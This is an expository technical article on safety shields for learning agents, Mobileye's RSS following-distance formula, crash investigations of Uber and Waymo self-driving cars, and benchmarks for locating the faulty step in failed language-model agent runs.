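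The guarantee holds only if the abstraction covers everything the real surroundings can do. If the pipe delivered 3 liters per second instead of 2, the shield would still allow the valve to open at 93 liters, and the tank could overflow. If the surroundings do something the abstraction rules out, the calculation counts the game as won, because the guarantee doesn't cover that case, and the shield allows every action from then on. A wrong assumption also explains why the Seaquest submarine always ran out of oxygen under its old shield.

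An abstraction that allows for too many possibilities marks too many states as dangerous. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a delivery drone flying among buildings in a southwest wind. The worst-case calculation marks cells up to three moves from a building as dangerous, because the wind could push the drone off course on every move, however unlikely that is.

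### A minimum distance between cars

Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye instead wrote the boundary as a formula, in a model they call *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS).

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* argues that driving many miles can't establish that a car is safe. People cause about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and the paper assumes society will want machines to be a thousand times safer, at one per billion hours. A car that causes one per 100 million hours misses that target by a factor of ten, yet it would have about a 37 percent chance of completing a 100-million-hour test without a fatal accident. Every change to its software would also require a new test.

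The aim is a car that never causes an accident for which it is to blame, rather than one that never crashes. A car in the middle of a busy highway can't stop the vehicles around it from driving into it, and a rule against ever being there would amount to "staying in the garage".

For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

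or zero if this is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time it may still be accelerating at up to a. After that, it brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at B at most. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

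Suppose both cars are traveling at 20 meters per second, the response time is 0.5 seconds, and a, b and B are 3, 4 and 8 meters per second squared. Before it brakes, the rear car could travel 10 + 0.4 meters and reach 21.5 meters per second. It then needs 57.8 meters to stop, and the front car needs 25. The minimum gap is 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 meters.

The formula also gives the point of no return in the example of the car that braked too late for a stationary obstacle. With a front speed of zero, braking of 5 m/s², no acceleration and a response time of one decision, or 0.1 seconds, the car made its mistake at 2 + 40 = 42 meters from the obstacle. For a human overseer, ρ has to be the person's response time. In the example with two moving cars, raising ρ to one second increases the required gap from 43 to 63 meters.

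A short proof by induction extends the formula to the whole drive, which solves the checking problem. At each step, the rear car may choose any acceleration that will leave a safe gap at the next step even if the front car brakes as hard as it can. If there is none, the rear car must brake fully. This works because the gap was safe when the emergency braking began, and a safe gap is defined as one from which braking avoids a crash. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which uses RSS as a case study in formal verification, describes the result as an envelope. A car may accelerate and brake as it likes until it leaves the envelope, when it must carry out a prescribed *proper response*.

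RSS also avoids leaving a boxed-in car with one rule that forbids braking and another that forbids everything else. It makes the rear car responsible for keeping the gap, so the front car may brake, up to the limit B. As a result, RSS doesn't protect the front car from being hit from behind.

### Blame time

In the first version of RSS, the *blame time* of a crash is the first moment before the accident when one car was in the other's path and the gap was unsafe. In the later version, it is the start of the unbroken dangerous period that ended in the crash, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mostly call it the danger threshold. Under the first version, the rear car is to blame if the cars were already in the same lane. If one car cut in too closely, both are to blame, except a car that was well centered in its lane and not moving sideways faster than the other. Under the later version, a car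 is responsible if it did not carry out the proper response.

The blame time can come long before the point of no return, although the first version describes it as intuitively the same moment. Suppose a car follows another at 20 meters per second with a gap of 40 meters for ten minutes. The front car then brakes to a stop at 8 meters per second squared, and the rear car hits it without braking. The front car stopped after 25 meters, so the rear car had 65 meters to stop and needed 50. It could still have avoided the crash by braking within 0.75 seconds of the front car, so the point of no return came at the end of that time. The blame time came ten minutes earlier, when the gap first fell below 43 meters. At ten decisions a second, the rear car made about 6,000 decisions in between, and a rule that enforced the 43-meter gap would have corrected the car from the start.

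Two investigators with the same record of speeds and positions will find the same moment without simulating what would have happened otherwise, as a but-for test requires. They must first agree on the parameters, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set. With a response time of 0.3 seconds instead of 0.5, the minimum gap in the example would be about 36 meters, so the car following at 40 meters would have been at a safe distance until the front car braked.

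Even with agreed parameters, the blame time may be unclear. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that one must exist, because the gap is certainly unsafe at the moment of impact. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018), which restates RSS in formal logic, finds its existence less obvious once the model includes the cars' delays, and notes that the two cars could have different blame times.

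A car that isn't to blame for a crash may still have been able to prevent it. The later version of RSS therefore also requires a car to take evasive action when another road user breaks the rules, if it can do so without causing another accident. This duty applies only once the situation is dangerous.

### A crash the formula missed

In the highway study, Shperberg and colleagues found that RSS covers most of the mistakes their cars made. Their expert's rule against hitting the vehicle in front is a version of the distance formula. But they also found avoidable crashes that RSS does not cover. In one, two other vehicles collided at an intersection, and the impact pushed one into the path of the learning car, which hit it. RSS predicts that other vehicles will keep moving roughly as they are, which was enough to predict the first collision but not how it would change the vehicle's motion.

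Shperberg and colleagues conclude that a car should be careful whenever it predicts that others are about to collide, and that nobody can foresee every such case. The example supports the second conclusion but doesn't contradict the proof behind RSS, which covers only accidents for which the car is to blame. A car that runs into a vehicle thrown into its path may well be blameless, but the crash still matters to someone who wants to prevent catastrophes.

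A designer can combine the two approaches. Shperberg and colleagues' shield accepts rules at the start, so it could begin with RSS and add a rule after each crash that RSS did not prevent.

### Allowing only what the agent can undo

A robot often has no formula or reliable model for setting safety limits. In *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017), the robot learns the limits by training a *forward policy* to do the task and a *reset policy* to return it to its starting state. Before the forward policy's action takes effect, the program checks Q, the reset policy's estimate of how well it could recover afterward. If Q is below a threshold, the program discards the action and the reset policy takes over. When the reset policy earns 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, Q estimates the probability that the return will succeed.

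In this scheme, nobody has to identify which action was the mistake. An action that leads into a dead-end state gets a low Q-value because the reset policy can't get back from there, even if the visible failure comes much later. The estimate is unreliable in states the robot has never visited, so Eysenbach and colleagues train several networks, 20 in most experiments. A cautious version blocks an action if any of the estimates is below the threshold, and an optimistic version blocks it only if all of them are.

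They tested the method in simulation and counted how often a person would have had to reset the robot by hand:

- In a task where a robot arm pushes a puck that it can knock out of reach, the method learned somewhat more slowly than ordinary training but reached the same reward with half the manual resets.
- A two-legged runner on a cliff needed about a tenth as many manual resets and ended with a higher reward. Ordinary training wasted time stuck in states it couldn't leave.
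- In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78 percent without lengthening training.

The method still can't prevent the first catastrophe. Eysenbach and colleagues write that the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. They also treat all manual resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

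Whether an action can be undone is an imperfect test of whether it is safe. The method assumes that the robot can return from at least one of the states in which it has done its task. A robot that has to cut or glue something would not meet this condition, and its reset policy would learn to block the work itself. The method could also allow harmful actions, which is more dangerous. In the puck task, the reset policy's reward depends on how far the puck is from its starting place. A similar reward for a car would depend only on where the car ends up, so a car that hit a cyclist and then returned to its starting place would count as successfully reset.

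The second policy in Zhang and colleagues' dead-end method avoids this mismatch because it learns only to stay safe. An agent can therefore do something irreversible as long as it can still avoid the catastrophe.

### What wide margins cost

A car that keeps its distance uses more of the road. The table shows the minimum gap from the RSS formula for cars at 20 meters per second, and how many cars per hour could pass a point in one lane if each were 5 meters long and kept exactly that gap:

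| Assumptions | Minimum gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example above | 43 m | 1,500 |
| Response time of 1 second | 63 m | 1,100 |
| Own braking of 8 m/s² instead of 4 | 14 m | 3,700 |

The third row shows how much of the gap comes from assuming that the front car can brake twice as hard as the rear car. In dense traffic, other drivers are also more likely to pull into a gap as long as 43 meters. According to Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* page, the car brakes as soon as the gap is too small and keeps braking until it has restored the gap or stopped.

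Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cut one safety margin for this reason. The vehicle in front might be hiding a stopped one and swerve around it at the last moment. A car traveling at 30 meters per second that can brake at 10 meters per second squared would need a gap of about 45 meters to stop in time, and highway drivers commonly keep much less. RSS therefore lets a car assume that the vehicle in front is keeping a proper distance from whatever is ahead of it. If that assumption is false, the car may hit the stopped vehicle without having broken a rule, while the driver who swerved and did break one avoids the crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that no one is clearly responsible for such an accident.

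Learned limits can also stop an agent from doing its task. In Eysenbach and colleagues' grid world, the cautious version never solved the task when the threshold was too high, because the threshold blocked the exploration needed to find the goal. The LavaGrid agent that avoided mistakes by standing still had the same problem.

One remedy is to accept some risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) argues that taking small risks in the short term may let an agent explore efficiently and so limit its risk in the long term. Its shields are adjustable. In Pac-Man and a simulated robot warehouse, shielded agents had fewer safety violations and performed better than unshielded ones.

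Limiting the risk of each action doesn't necessarily limit the total risk, however. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, an agent passes through four states, and in each it can choose a safe action or one that fails with probability 0.1. The total risk should be at most 0.1, so the agent may take the risky action only once. Suppose the shield allows the risky action whenever the risk from the current state on would stay within the limit if the agent chose safe actions afterward. The shield then allows it in every state, and an agent that takes it all four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. To prevent this, the shield has to keep track of the risks the agent has already taken.

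### Shields in 2025 and 2026

According to Könighofer and colleagues, shield computations could handle models with billions of states by 2025, though real applications may need far more. Designers reduce the model by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety, such as the drone's destination. They usually set a maximum risk over a limited number of steps, such as the length of a mission, because even a very unlikely accident becomes almost certain given unlimited time. This brings back a blind spot, because a mistake whose consequences come after the last step counts as safe.

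If a shield replaces the agent's chosen action, an ordinary learning algorithm may credit the resulting reward to the original action, which never happened. Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action that the shield carried out. Some widely used algorithms, including PPO, have versions that avoid the problem by taking a list of forbidden actions in advance.

A shield is usually a large table of allowed actions, which a person can't easily read. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, convert it into a series of small decision trees. The first sorts the current state into one of four groups:

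- *safe*, if every action has an acceptably low risk
- *critical*, if only some actions do
- *dangerous*, if none do
- *unsafe*, if the agent has already broken the rule

In a dangerous state, their shield allows only the least risky action. This is a better default than that of the highway study's program, which chose at random when its rules forbade every action.

An operator can ask why the shield blocked an action. In one example, a vehicle is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7, and the shield won't let the vehicle keep its speed. If it did, the vehicle would be at position 5 after the next step, and even braking from there would end in a collision within two more steps. A crash investigator would look for the same explanation after a collision. The trees in the experiments were several orders of magnitude smaller than the original shields, but they are based on the model's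 predictions, so an operator can't use them to discover that the model is wrong.

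## Finding the cause of real vehicle accidents

Shperberg and colleagues assumed that experts can find the mistake behind a rare accident. A crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a good test of that assumption because the car recorded almost everything. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a stretch of road four lanes wide. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in emergencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents without assigning fault, spent 20 months on the case and reported its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

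### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 44 mph, or 20 meters per second, the same speed as the car in the earlier braking example. Its sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then tried to classify her and predict where she would go:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
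| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | alternately vehicle and unknown object | along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
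| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions and treated her as a new object that appeared to be standing still. When a classification lasted long enough to build up a history of positions, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along it. It also did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

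At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 meters per second cubed. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers. During that second the software was supposed to check the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but the software did not alert her.

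The one-second delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. Hard braking could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had designed the software not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator had been looking down toward a phone that was streaming a television show from about 6 seconds to 1 second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after.

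### Where the point of no return was

The last moment at which braking could have stopped the car in time depends on who is braking. These estimates use the speeds in the log and ignore the woman's own movement:

| Who brakes, and how | Distance needed | Latest start before impact |
|---|---|---|
| A driver, using all the grip of the tires | 21 m | 1.1 s |
| The software, if it reached its limit of 7 m/s² at once | 27 m | 1.5 s |
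| The software, if its braking built up at 5 m/s³ | 41 m | 2.2 s |

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully about 2 seconds before impact. It apparently based this on the 2.1 seconds the car would have needed to stop. But a car that brakes steadily to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover at constant speed in the same time, so the driver could have started braking somewhat later.

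Under the software's own limits, the crash became unavoidable about 2.2 seconds before impact. At that moment, the software logged a bicycle traveling along the next lane. The root-cause action was therefore holding 44 mph with a bicycle in the next lane, which drivers routinely do when they pass a cyclist on a wide road. A ban on that state-action pair would stop the car from passing cyclists. A more precise ban, on holding speed when someone is walking into the car's path, would not have applied, because the software had not predicted that the woman would enter it. A shield using the same predictions would also have allowed the action.

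The software also handed over to the operator too late. If she had been watching and had reacted 0.6 seconds after the software registered the emergency, full braking would have slowed the car but not stopped it in time. To prevent the crash, she would have had to notice the woman while the software still predicted a clear path.

### Candidate causes and the rules they support

The NTSB's findings contain candidate causes at every level, from the software's output to state policy. Each supports a different rule:

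| Candidate cause | Rule it supports |
|---|---|
| The software discarded the woman's earlier positions when her classification changed | Keep an object's history when its classification changes |
| The software did not expect people to cross outside a crosswalk | Allow for a pedestrian crossing anywhere |
| The software held back the brakes, then did not brake hard | Brake at once, even if only to soften the impact |
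| Uber had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking | Keep a second, independent braking system running |
| The operator was looking at her phone | Track the operator's gaze and sound an alert |
| Uber had replaced two operators with one and rarely checked its camera recordings | Put two people in the car and review the recordings |
| Arizona did not review testing plans | Require approval before tests on public roads |
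| The woman crossed at night where there was no crosswalk | Make the median unsuitable for walking |

The NTSB determined that the *probable cause* was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing factors at Uber, which it attributed to the company's poor safety culture: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. The other contributing factors were that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's transportation department provided insufficient oversight.

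None of these is an action by the driving system. The NTSB did criticize the software's design in its detailed findings, but as a risk Uber failed to manage. The NTSB's six recommendations concern safety plans, reviews and permits, not how a car should drive.

Of the possible causes, only the decision to hold back the brakes resembles a single faulty action, and banning it alone would have achieved little. If braking had started 1.2 seconds before impact but built up at the old rate, the car would still have hit the woman at more than 30 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed hard braking to soften an impact, and let braking build up four times as fast. Together, these changes would have cut the impact speed to a little over 20 mph.

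The probable cause is also a poor guide to the best rule. Uber already prohibited operators from using phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking the rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. This operator had never been in trouble. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. On the fatal trip she spent 34 percent of the driving time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB cites research showing that people detect failures less well when a system rarely fails. A safer agent took more of an overseer's time in the Atari experiments, and in Tempe the system's reliability probably also made the operator less attentive.

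The experts reconstructed the events to within a tenth of a second, but they did not identify a single state-action pair as the cause. The crash needed several failures at once. An attentive operator would probably have prevented it. In simulations, the later software also prevented it, and Volvo's braking system did so in most versions of the scene. Preventing any one of these failures might have been enough, so the choice among the rules depends on which is most reliable and also prevents other crashes.

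### A recall that corrected one decision

A December 2025 robotaxi recall comes closer to banning an action. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, found that its cars would stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drive on before the lights went off or the stop arm folded back. Waymo explained the cause in a filing to the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

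The fault came from a new software release combined with an older feature that kept the cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. The release, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September 2025, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off. The older feature had not caused this before the release.

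Waymo treated the decision to move off as the step to correct. The updated software no longer gives keeping out of another vehicle's way priority over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. This is close to a standard example of a shield rule. Waymo traced the first known case to September 22, identified the fault in October, and updated all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

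The violations continued, however. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 23 by late January 2026, some of them after the recall. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars. The regulator found that most of the incidents came after the fix and intends to determine what caused them, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026). Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March 2026.

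One of the later incidents shows that the same outcome can have another cause. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

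The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for this incident. But the car acted on a wrong answer about the signals from a person whose job was to help it, and a rule against moving off while the signals are on can't work in that case. In Shperberg and colleagues' terms, the two failures belong to different equivalence classes, and the recall dealt with only one of them.

### Rerunning a crash with one decision changed

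Engineers often test a candidate cause by *simulated replay*. They load the recorded positions of everyone in the scene, change something about the car, and see whether the crash still happens.

The Tempe investigation used two such replays. Volvo tested its own emergency braking, which Uber had disabled partly because its radar could interfere with Uber's. The engineers assumed perfect sensors and built 20 versions of the scene, with different walking speeds and crossing angles. The braking started 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. The car missed the woman in 17 versions and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Uber reran the scene with its software from September 2018. In that replay, the software recognized her as a pedestrian 88 meters away, braked more than 4 seconds before the original impact, and avoided the crash. Uber had changed several parts of the software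 by then, so its replay doesn't show which change prevented the crash.

In Volvo's 17 successful versions, the car slowed enough for the woman to walk out of its way, assuming she kept walking in a straight line at a constant speed. In the real recording, she looked over her shoulder toward the car about a second before the collision. If braking had made her hesitate, the car might have hit her at low speed in some of those versions.

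Replaying a recorded crash with one decision changed is most reliable when that decision came just before the crash, because other road users in the replay still follow their recorded paths. Suppose engineers slow a car from 20 to 15 meters per second ten seconds before a collision. By the original moment of impact, it is 50 meters behind its recorded position. If another car was following 40 meters behind, that second car drives through the slower one in the replay. A real driver would have braked, and a pedestrian might have crossed earlier or waited.

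*DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a policy trained on fixed recordings can overfit to one sequence of events, which may make it more dangerous. The other road users can instead be given behavior models so that they react to the car, but then they probably won't repeat the unusual behavior that caused the problem, and the replay no longer tests it.

The result also depends on which decision the engineers leave unchanged. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA (2026), she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time. Waymo said in a statement quoted by Blad that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The statement also said the company's model predicts that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child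 at about 14 mph.

That comparison is about braking and keeps the approach speed at 17 mph, but NHTSA is also investigating how the cars are meant to behave near schools, including whether they keep to speed limits. Braking that slows a car from 17 to 6 mph would stop a car starting below about 16 mph in the same distance, so if the car had braked just as hard from the same spot at 15 mph, it would have stopped before reaching her. As with the obstacle hidden behind a bend, the decision to examine may be how fast the car approached a place it couldn't see into.

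### When a safety driver takes over

Crashes are rare, so engineers also study *disengagements*, in which a safety driver takes control from the software. Zhou and colleagues started from 2,843 disengagements recorded by robotaxis in Beijing and Guangzhou. They list three problems with training a driving policy directly on such recordings. The policy may have failed some time before the takeover, each kind of event may occur only once, and some takeovers aren't caused by a fault, for example when a driver feels like driving for a while.

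Their method looks for the cause in the behavior of other road users:

1. A neural network learns, from the policy's own training history, to predict where nearby road users will go.
2. For each moment before the takeover, the network generates 1,000 positions that a given road user might reach one second later.
3. If the position the road user actually reached has a probability below 0.01 percent, the program marks the behavior as unfamiliar.
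4. The cause starts at the first unfamiliar moment and ends at the takeover.
5. If nobody did anything unfamiliar, the program classifies the takeover as casual and excludes it from training.

The argument for where the cause starts is that learned policies tend to fail in situations unlike those they were trained on, and that one such failure can begin a chain of states that ends in a crash.

The researchers rebuilt 100 cases of each of two types in a driving simulator. In one, a pedestrian or cyclist rushes across the road. In the other, a vehicle overtakes the robotaxi and cuts in sharply. They then retrained the policy on fewer than five cases of each type. In some training runs, the other road user repeated the unfamiliar behavior. In others, a behavior model took over at the start of the cause, so the policy also encountered people who did nothing unusual. The tests included milder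 versions of both situations, to check that the policy had not become too cautious:

| Training method | Rushing across: collisions | Completed | Cutting in: collisions | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying the recording | 45% | 55% | 42% | 58% |
| Cause starts at a random moment | 12% | 49% | 35% | 50% |
| Cause starts at the first unfamiliar moment | 0% | 82% | 6% | 81% |

In the remaining runs the car got stuck. Even the best policy got stuck in 18 percent of the runs where someone rushed across, so part of its safety came from stopping and not starting again.

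The researchers also tried four fixed starting points. Training hardly improved the policy when the simulation began at the takeover, which supports the view that the failure comes earlier. But the earliest start was not the best either. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied how far before a violation their language model looked.

### Whether unfamiliar means causal

These results show that the first unfamiliar moment is a good place to start training. It is harder to tell whether that moment also caused the accident, because the study had no independent record of where the fault began.

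The test of casual takeovers used no real takeovers. The researchers treated 2,400 moments of ordinary driving as casual takeovers and checked whether the program found a cause. It correctly found none in 92.5 percent of them. In the other 7.5 percent, a road user did something unfamiliar that had no consequences, so unfamiliar behavior can't be a cause in itself.

False alarms of this kind also add up over a recording. The program checks every half second, or 20 times in a ten-second recording. If each check had an independent 7.5 percent chance of a false alarm, 79 percent of recordings would contain at least one, and any false alarm before the real cause would make the program place the start of the cause too early. The researchers reduced the error to 0.3 percent per check by ignoring road users more than 20 meters away, which would lower the figure for a whole recording to about 6 percent.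 But a car at 20 meters per second needs 40 meters to stop with the brakes in the earlier example, so on a fast road the real cause may be more than 20 meters away.

A second test covered takeovers not caused by the driving policy. It used a simulated road with garbage on it, and a planning program that could detect the garbage stood in for the driver. The method correctly found no fault in the policy in 94.7 percent of 600 moments. It's unclear how well the method would classify takeovers by real drivers, who have many more reasons to step in.

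Engineers can also ask the driver why they took over. In Uber's test cars, a tablet showed two icons for ten seconds after a takeover, one for a potentially hazardous situation and one for odd behavior without a hazard. The driver's answer separates the two kinds of takeover without a prediction model, but it doesn't show when the trouble began.

The method can also miss a cause completely. Zhou and colleagues study only abnormal behavior by other road users, which excludes mistakes the car makes in familiar situations. If a policy brakes too late for a stationary obstacle and the safety driver steps in, every other road user has behaved as predicted. The program would class the takeover as casual and discard it, even though training should correct the late braking.

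The Tempe crash might have been another such case. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. A network trained on those drives might have classified the woman's path as familiar, even though the driving software could not predict it.

A car can measure unfamiliarity as events unfold, but not the cause of a crash. In Tempe, the software had changed its classification of the woman three times by about 3.8 seconds before impact, when the car was still more than 70 meters away. A rule to slow down whenever the software keeps changing its classification of an object would have applied then, before anyone knew a crash was coming. But the rule would also slow the car for many harmless objects, and Uber had held back braking to avoid reacting to false alarms.

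## Finding the faulty step in language-model agents

Agents built on language models work in software, so their failures should be easier to investigate than a car crash. These agents search the web, write code or call *tools*, which are programs that do one job, such as looking up an order. The log records the agent's reasoning, action and result at each step. An engineer can read the whole log and can often restart the work partway through, which is impossible with a real car crash.

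An error often shows up at a later step than the one that caused it. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to count the films two rankings had in common. One agent retrieved a correct table at step 12, but another misread it at step 16 and left out *Demon Slayer*, which was in tenth place. As a result, the team answered five at step 19 instead of six.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, operated computers or analyzed scientific data. In 84 percent of the failed software and computer runs, the last step looked correct on its own. In software work, a step was wrong 3 percent of the time after a correct step and 40 percent of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5 and 58 percent. Invalid commands and similar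 faulty actions were the most common kind of mistake, but only 35 percent of them were new errors. The rest followed from the agent's earlier mistakes.

### A benchmark of labeled failures

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for this problem. Who&When contains 184 failed runs by 127 teams of agents trying to answer real-world questions. The task is to name the agent responsible and the step at which it made the *decisive error*.

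A decisive error is defined counterfactually. A mistake at step t of a failed run is decisive if the run would have succeeded with the same steps before t, a correct action at t, and later actions adjusted to be correct too. If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest is the decisive error.

Taken literally, this definition can pick out a different step than backward induction does. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 5 that it could still repair, and another at step 20 that it can't. Correcting step 5 and everything after it makes the run succeed, so step 5 is the earliest decisive error. Backward induction instead picks step 20, where the agent entered the dead-end state.

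Three experts labeled the runs by reading the logs, without carrying out the test. When several agents had made mistakes, the experts had to choose the most severe one. The labeling took about 84 hours in total. Each expert was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels, and they settled these cases by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues then asked a language model, GPT-4o, to do the same job in three ways. Reading the whole log at once worked best for naming the faulty agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5 percent. Reading it step by step and stopping at the first mistake worked best for naming the faulty step, but was right only 14.2 percent of the time. For teams that never took more than ten steps, reading the whole log at once found the faulty step less often than random guessing would have. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had an accuracy close to zero.

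### Where accuracy stood in late 2026

Accuracy has risen a great deal since then, but mostly on short runs:

| Benchmark | Origin of the errors | Average steps per run | Best accuracy for the exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | the agents' own | 22 | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, text runs | inserted deliberately | 7.5 (whole benchmark) | 80.3% |
| Traverse, software repair | the agents' own | 28 | 26.8% |
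| Traverse, computer use | the agents' own | 33 | 32.3% |
| LongRCA Bench | the agents' own | 156 | 24.1% |

The first two results come from Deng and colleagues, whose method asks a language model to draw a graph of which steps used other steps' outputs. The model then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. Who&When Pro is easier partly because its builders inserted the errors themselves, so they know which step is faulty.

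Rahman and colleagues built the Traverse benchmark from their runs, and the figures are for the best of six leading models. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. The researchers trained a model called Scout on human labels. It has only four billion parameters, but it located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger models.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected failures from much longer runs. In one, a travel-planning agent recorded the price of one night's lodging as the price of two nights. A later check corrected a different mistake in the budget but not this one. Half of the faulty steps came 48 or more steps before the end. The 24.1 percent in the table is for a fairly cheap model. On a sample of 200 runs, the best result with any of five models was 31.5 percent.

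### How far people agree

These accuracies measure agreement with human labels, and people don't always agree with one another. In LongRCA Bench, two people who labeled the same run chose the same step 40.3 percent of the time, and chose steps more than 20 apart 38.1 percent of the time. A model that matches the final label in a quarter of cases is therefore closer to human performance than it seems from its accuracy alone.

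Other teams report higher agreement, usually as *kappa*, a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.73 for the first mistake in Traverse and also 0.73 in *CodeTracer* (2026), where people started from the failing test and repeatedly asked which earlier decision had led to the problem. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports 0.64 on a similar measure for the faulty step.

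Agreement differs partly because researchers treat unclear cases differently. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people labeled 110 failed programming runs. In 24 runs, no two people chose the same step, and the researchers excluded these runs. Agreement on the other 86 was 0.67. On customer-service conversations, where runs are shorter, it was 0.91. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 across several labels, but the two annotators began from a draft written by a language model, which may have drawn them toward the same answer.

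People agree much more often on whether a run failed than on which step caused the failure. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), two annotators gave the same verdict on whether a run failed for 89 to 99 percent of runs, depending on the agent.

### Restarting the agent from each step

In software, an engineer can test a label instead of arguing about it. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this for an agent that repairs bugs in real programs:

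1. They ran the agent eight times on each of 150 tasks and selected failed runs from tasks that it solved two to six times.
2. They carried out the recorded commands again in a fresh *container*, an isolated copy of the software environment, and checked that every command had the same result as before.
3. They saved the container at regular intervals, let the agent continue many times from each saved point, and counted how often it succeeded.
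4. Where the success rate fell sharply between two points, they tested the steps in between.

In one run, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations started just before step 6 and in none of 32 started just after it. Step 6 was a harmless-looking file search, after which the agent focused on the wrong part of the program.

The researchers did this for 47 failed runs, which took 15,576 continuations. They also asked four language models to label the first mistake in each run. Only seven of the 188 answers named the step with the largest drop in the agent's chance of success. At two thirds of the labeled steps the researchers tested, the chance of success did not fall. Of the 162 answers that named a step, 43 named one after the point of no return, the step from which the researchers could be confident that the agent would succeed less than 15 percent of the time. A human annotator did only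 slightly better, since the chance of success did not fall at five of the ten labeled steps tested.

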